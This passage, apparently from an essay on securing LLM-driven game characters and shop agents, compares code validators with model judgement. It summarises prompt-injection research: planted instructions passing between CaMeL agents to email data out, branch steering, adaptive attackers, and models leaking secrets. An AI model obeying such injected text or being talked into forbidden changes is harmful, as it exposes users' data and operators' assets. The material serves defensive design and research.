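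Researchers who promote a rival to CaMeL have little reason to get the best out of it, and *SecureClaw* ran an adapted version. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who are extending CaMeL, also found a large loss of ordinary work. The loss fell to 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Progent kept far more of the ordinary work than CaMeL, but in *Kairos* it let through 11.5 per cent of attacks with one model and 5.4 per cent with the other.

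Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL has to plan before it sees the data. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list, the model can't plan jobs it hasn't read about. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks also succeed most often on such tasks. Without a defence, 87.5 per cent of standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 43.3 and 63.9 per cent in two groups of more precise requests.

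A game validator can avoid much of this drop in task completion. It checks each change as the model proposes it, so the model can see the result of one step before choosing the next. CaMeL's low completion rates are therefore a poor guide to how much the merchant's sale rule would reduce completion.

Ma and colleagues also tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker, a language model that revised each planted text six times, seeing only how often the text had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack's success rate against the filter PIGuard from 0 to 28 per cent. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions but also asks a model whether a text conflicts with the user's task, the rate rose from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording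 an attack can't defeat a design that tracks where each value came from, as long as its policies are correct. That argument doesn't depend on the number of tries, although six revisions are few compared with the 800 tries that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

### A gap between two secure agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues did find a way around CaMeL when one agent instructs another. In their example, a coordinating agent has to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. It asks a database agent for the data, and an attacker has planted an instruction in that data to email everything to an outside address. CaMeL keeps this text away from the two agents' planning models, so both carry on as intended. The coordinator then puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model reads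 the attacker's text in the summary and adds a step that emails the data to the outside address.

The attack worked even though all three agents used CaMeL. The remedy is to pass the summary in a separate field that the third agent's planning model never reads, and to have the program reject any instruction built from looked-up data. With these changes, all 949 attacks on each of the five models failed. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's code can still mislabel a value that an untrusted condition determined, so the implementation is weaker than the design.

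The forged board minutes in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom reached the managing agent by a similar route, as a report from its own shopkeeper. A game could have the same weakness if a guard character passes a player's claim to the captain, and the captain's model treats it as a report from the guard.

### Taking a tool away

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared a defence that relies on wording with one enforced by the program, in a very small test of tool use. The agent may only open a support ticket, but text from another tool contains an instruction to send an external email. Two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, each faced eight cases. Without a defence, they chose the forbidden action in 15 of the 16 cases. Marking the text as untrusted reduced this to 11. When the program removed the forbidden tool's name and the attacker's code word from the input,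 the models never chose the forbidden action.

These models are far weaker than those a commercial service would use, so the 15 failures are weak evidence about current products. The result of zero is due more to the design, because a model is unlikely to name a tool that was never mentioned to it. But a player can type the name, as Freysa's winner did with both tools. The program therefore also has to check what the model proposes. The experiment didn't include this check because it didn't execute any actions.

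Alpay and Alpay give a formula for the two protections together. Let *q* be the chance that the forbidden item is still visible to the model, *p* the chance that the model then proposes the forbidden action, and *δ* an upper limit on the chance that it does so without having seen the item. If the validator misses at most a share *r* of forbidden proposals, then

chance of a forbidden change ≤ *r* × (*q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × *δ*).

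If players can always type the tool's name, *q* is 1 and the limit becomes *r* × *p*. If a player fools the model nine times in ten, the risk is zero when the validator has a correct rule for the case (*r* = 0) and 90 per cent when it has no such rule (*r* = 1). An average value of *r* would be misleading, because a player who finds the one missing rule will keep exploiting the gap.

Developers can test a validator without waiting for someone to fool the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attack had succeeded. A studio could do the same by replacing the merchant's model with a few lines of code that propose whatever a player asks for. If the stored state still obeys the rules after thousands of such proposals, enforcing them doesn't depend on the merchant's judgement.

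### When the user is the attacker

In all these agent tests, the user is assumed to be honest. The retail benchmark by Hashemi Rad and colleagues is closer to a game, because its simulated customers argue for refunds and account changes that the written policy forbids but the tools can still carry out. Across six models, the two defences tested reduced the failure rate by only 8.35 to 9.41 per cent on average. The failure rate rose by 17.01 per cent when the customer first asked for help with an unrelated, honest task in the same conversation. A rule in the refund code would handle the second request the same way with or without the first.

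A failure in this benchmark can also mean that the assistant resisted the customer but didn't complete a refund the policy allowed. Code that blocks a forbidden gift card doesn't make the assistant offer the permitted refund. Separation would therefore prevent only some of these failures, though probably the ones that cost the shop most.

### Correct state without an attacker

Code also tracks the state more accurately than a model when nobody is cheating. *Codified Finite-State Machines for Role-Playing* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simplified version of Mario. A finite-state machine is a list of possible states and the events that lead from one to another. Mario can be small, super, fire or out of the game, and a mushroom or a collision with an enemy changes his state. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version were given the rules as text, a starting state and a list of one to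 ten events, and had to give the final state. Two similar tests involved a soldier's alertness and a journey across a map.

Code got every answer right, while the models' accuracy fell as the lists grew longer. Letting the models reason step by step helped considerably but took about 25 times as long as running the code. The code's perfect score is unsurprising, since another state machine had produced the correct answers. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a current one would presumably manage ten steps more reliably. Even then, the developer would pay for many model calculations to do what a few lines of code do exactly.

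The advantage was smaller when the events required interpretation. Peng and colleagues also had models predict what characters from established stories would do next, using code to track each character's state. The code couldn't determine whether a scene contained a threat, so a model answered yes-or-no questions about it. For main characters, this method averaged 82.65 points out of 100, and the best alternative averaged 81.70. The score measures the predictions, not the accuracy of the state, but a gain of one point is small compared with the difference in the Mario test.

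Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, varied how much control the stored state had over the model. Their agent managed a 15-step purchasing project in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. Qwen3-235B handled 38 per cent of the projects without a mistake when it had only the conversation to go on. An accurate checklist in the prompt raised this to 55 per cent, and a direct instruction each turn, derived from the state, raised it to 84 per cent. It rose to 98 per cent when code also blocked actions that violated the state.

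In one example, the checklist marked a step as done, and the model acknowledged this in its reply but ordered the step again. By contrast, when code with a correct plan refused invalid requests, even an agent that tried to carry out every request got everything right. When the model reasoned before each reply, the gap narrowed, and the direct instruction and the refusing code no longer differed significantly.

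Enforcement didn't help everywhere. In a test based on airline customer service, it raised the large model's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent but changed nothing for a smaller model that rarely broke the rules. In another test, the agent had to recognise from free text when to act. The code there enforced a model's judgement, so it was only as reliable as that judgement, and the smaller agent did worse than with no help.

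### Games

Results from games mostly describe working prototypes. *Orchestrated Reality*, the engine that validates every proposed change, had about five informal testers over three months. Its developers also compared it with a single model that had no engine. They ran one to three scenes of a few turns each, and the grading model's scores varied so much that the paper reports no effect size. A larger planned study will measure players' enjoyment and attachment, not resistance to cheating.

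Song and colleagues tested accuracy with nobody trying to cheat, and Berlaimont and colleagues tested persuasion only against a judge model. Neither these studies nor *Orchestrated Reality* ran the same game with and without a validator while players attacked it. The case for separating the model from the state in games therefore rests on inference from other software. The inference is strong for stored facts, since a balance check works the same way in a game as in shop software. How often players would find gaps in the rules, or stop enjoying the game, is still a guess.

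### What separation leaves open

Giving a model only a few tools doesn't help if one is dangerous and the model alone decides when to use it, as in Freysa. In Alpay and Alpay's test, the program could remove the forbidden tool because the legitimate task never needed it. Freysa's organisers couldn't remove the tool that paid out the prize without ending the contest. A validator would have had nothing to check, because the only condition the organisers had set for payment was the model's approval.

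Many game decisions depend on something that no stored fact records, such as whether the lonely guard in *Where Winds Meet* has regained hope. A developer can sometimes add a fact to check, for example by having the guard ask for a letter from a particular villager. The letter in the player's inventory then determines whether the guard hands over his gift, and the conversation can change how he does it. This works for tasks that involve objects or places, but it would ruin a scene whose point is to find the right words.

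A permitted change can also be harmful. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack called branch steering, in which a fake button on a screen leads an agent to take a dangerous step that its plan allows under certain conditions. The attacker changes which part of the plan runs without adding anything to it. Similarly, if a customer-service program allows refunds of up to $50 without approval, a persuasive customer can collect $50 each time something goes slightly wrong, so the code has to check the total refunded as well as each request.

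Some exploits will come from missing rules, such as the minimum prices that the *Wall Street Journal*'s shop lacked. *Orchestrated Reality* acknowledges that its rules are necessarily incomplete. A missing rule can be worse than a model that people can trick, because anyone who has read about the gap can exploit it every time, but it is also easier to fix permanently.

The model's words can still contradict the state. During one 24-turn session of *Orchestrated Reality*, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other, because the stored state had no field for it. That is a small flaw in a story, but in a shop, if the code correctly refuses a refund and the model says it is on its way, the customer may spend money he doesn't have. For payments, the program should write the confirmation itself.

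A validator for state changes also can't protect secrets that the model has already received. Alpay and Alpay put another customer's secret into the input, along with an instruction to reveal it. The models revealed it in 3 of 16 cases without a defence and in 9 of 16 when markers labelled the text as untrusted. When the program removed that customer's record first, the models never revealed the secret. A detective game can protect a confession in the same way, by keeping it out of the model's input until the player has earned it. If the model playing the suspect needs to know that he is guilty, the developer has to accept that a player may get the model to reveal this early.

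### Capping what one judgement can release

Where the model has to judge, code can still limit what a wrong judgement costs. Suppose a game lets characters reward a good speech, and the program pays each player at most 50 gold a week for speeches, whatever the model decides. With 100,000 players, the loss can't exceed

100,000 × 50 = 5,000,000 gold a week.

This holds even if every player has a trick that never fails. If only 2 per cent of players cheat, they gain at most 100,000 gold in total. Whether 5 million gold is acceptable depends on the game's economy. If each player earns 500 gold a week by other means, the worst case adds 10 per cent to the money entering the game, which the developer could offset by slightly raising another price.

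The limit has to cover everything that follows from the judgement. One false friendship in *Where Winds Meet* brings gifts every week. If each gift is worth 50 gold, the player receives 2,600 gold over a year. In Hsu and colleagues' campus game, six replies can win the student over. A daily limit would slow the player down, but a patient one would still succeed.

A limit per player is in practice a limit per account, so someone with 20 free accounts can collect 1,000 gold a week and move it all to one character. The developer can prevent this by making the reward impossible to trade, or the program can set a weekly total for the whole game, such as 1 million gold. Extra accounts can't raise that total, but cheaters might use it up on the first day and leave honest players with nothing.

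A delay makes mistakes easier to reverse. If players can't spend the gold for 24 hours, an operator has that long to notice a suspicious pattern in the log and cancel the rewards before the false coins are used in trades with honest players. Delays and limits suit frequent, small rewards. If Freysa had paid at most $100 for each successful message, emptying the pool would have taken 474 successes, but few people would have paid over $400 to send a message.

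### What players and developers give up

Developers have to write the rules and keep them correct as the game changes. One rule for sales can cover every item with a price, so the work grows with the number of kinds of change, not the number of objects. The rules still limit what players can invent. If a player asks the blacksmith to melt down a sword and cast a bell, a human game master can add the bell to the player's sheet, but a program with no rule for bells has to refuse or let the blacksmith describe a bell that doesn't exist in the stored state.

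The validator takes very little time, but narrating only after the check requires a second model call. If each call takes three seconds, the player waits six. But moving decisions into code can save time. In the story experiment by Peng and colleagues, a model that updated the character's state by itself needed about 131 processing passes per turn, while code that asked a model only the necessary questions needed about 30.

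Refusals may bother players less than developers fear. *Orchestrated Reality* suggests, without testing it, that a refusal told as part of the story might make the world feel more real. Berlaimont and colleagues' players had doubts about the judge's refusals, which is evidence against this. But players may accept a refusal more easily when they lack the gold for an action than when a model finds the action incoherent.

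### How much authority should the model keep?

Some players and designers would object that persuading characters is the point of these games. Players of *Where Winds Meet* enjoyed inventing missing relatives and imaginary cats, and the gifts hardly mattered. Requiring the relatives to be real would have removed the best part of the feature to protect one point of Musicality. This argument is convincing for a private game with small rewards, where the developer can let the model decide and then correct occasional excesses.

 

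The argument weakens once players can trade what they win or compete over it. If a player talks a merchant out of a sword that sells for real money, the exploit also affects the people he outbids, who never agreed to it.

A developer might instead rely on a strong model behind several filters. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL brought no measurable gain in security and reduced the amount of ordinary work the model completed. Filters need no list of game rules, and they also catch offensive text, which a validator misses. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an approach between these two, in which a second model checks each database change against the conversation before it takes effect. The check can therefore use information that is missing from the stored facts.

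But the attacks in that test were fixed, and real players adapt. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest adapted their attacks and beat every model at least once. A false claim to have paid is also hard for a filter to distinguish from ordinary dialogue. Layered filters are a reasonable choice for a service whose main risk is what the model says, but for balances and inventories they leave a chance of failure that a simple check would remove.

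The strictest position is that code must hold all authority over consequential state. The protection then doesn't depend on which model the studio buys, how the next update behaves or how many players try to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues' agent attempted every request, and correct code made even that agent reliable. Taken literally, though, the position rules out any reward for a good speech, because no fixed rule can recognise one.

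A workable version uses the model's verdict as one input to a rule. The code checks that the player is in the right place, hasn't already had this week's reward and meets any other stored conditions, then gives a fixed reward if the model approves of the player's speech. The model's verdict still decides whether an eligible player gets the reward. A clever player will sometimes get it without deserving it, so the developer sets its size with that in mind.
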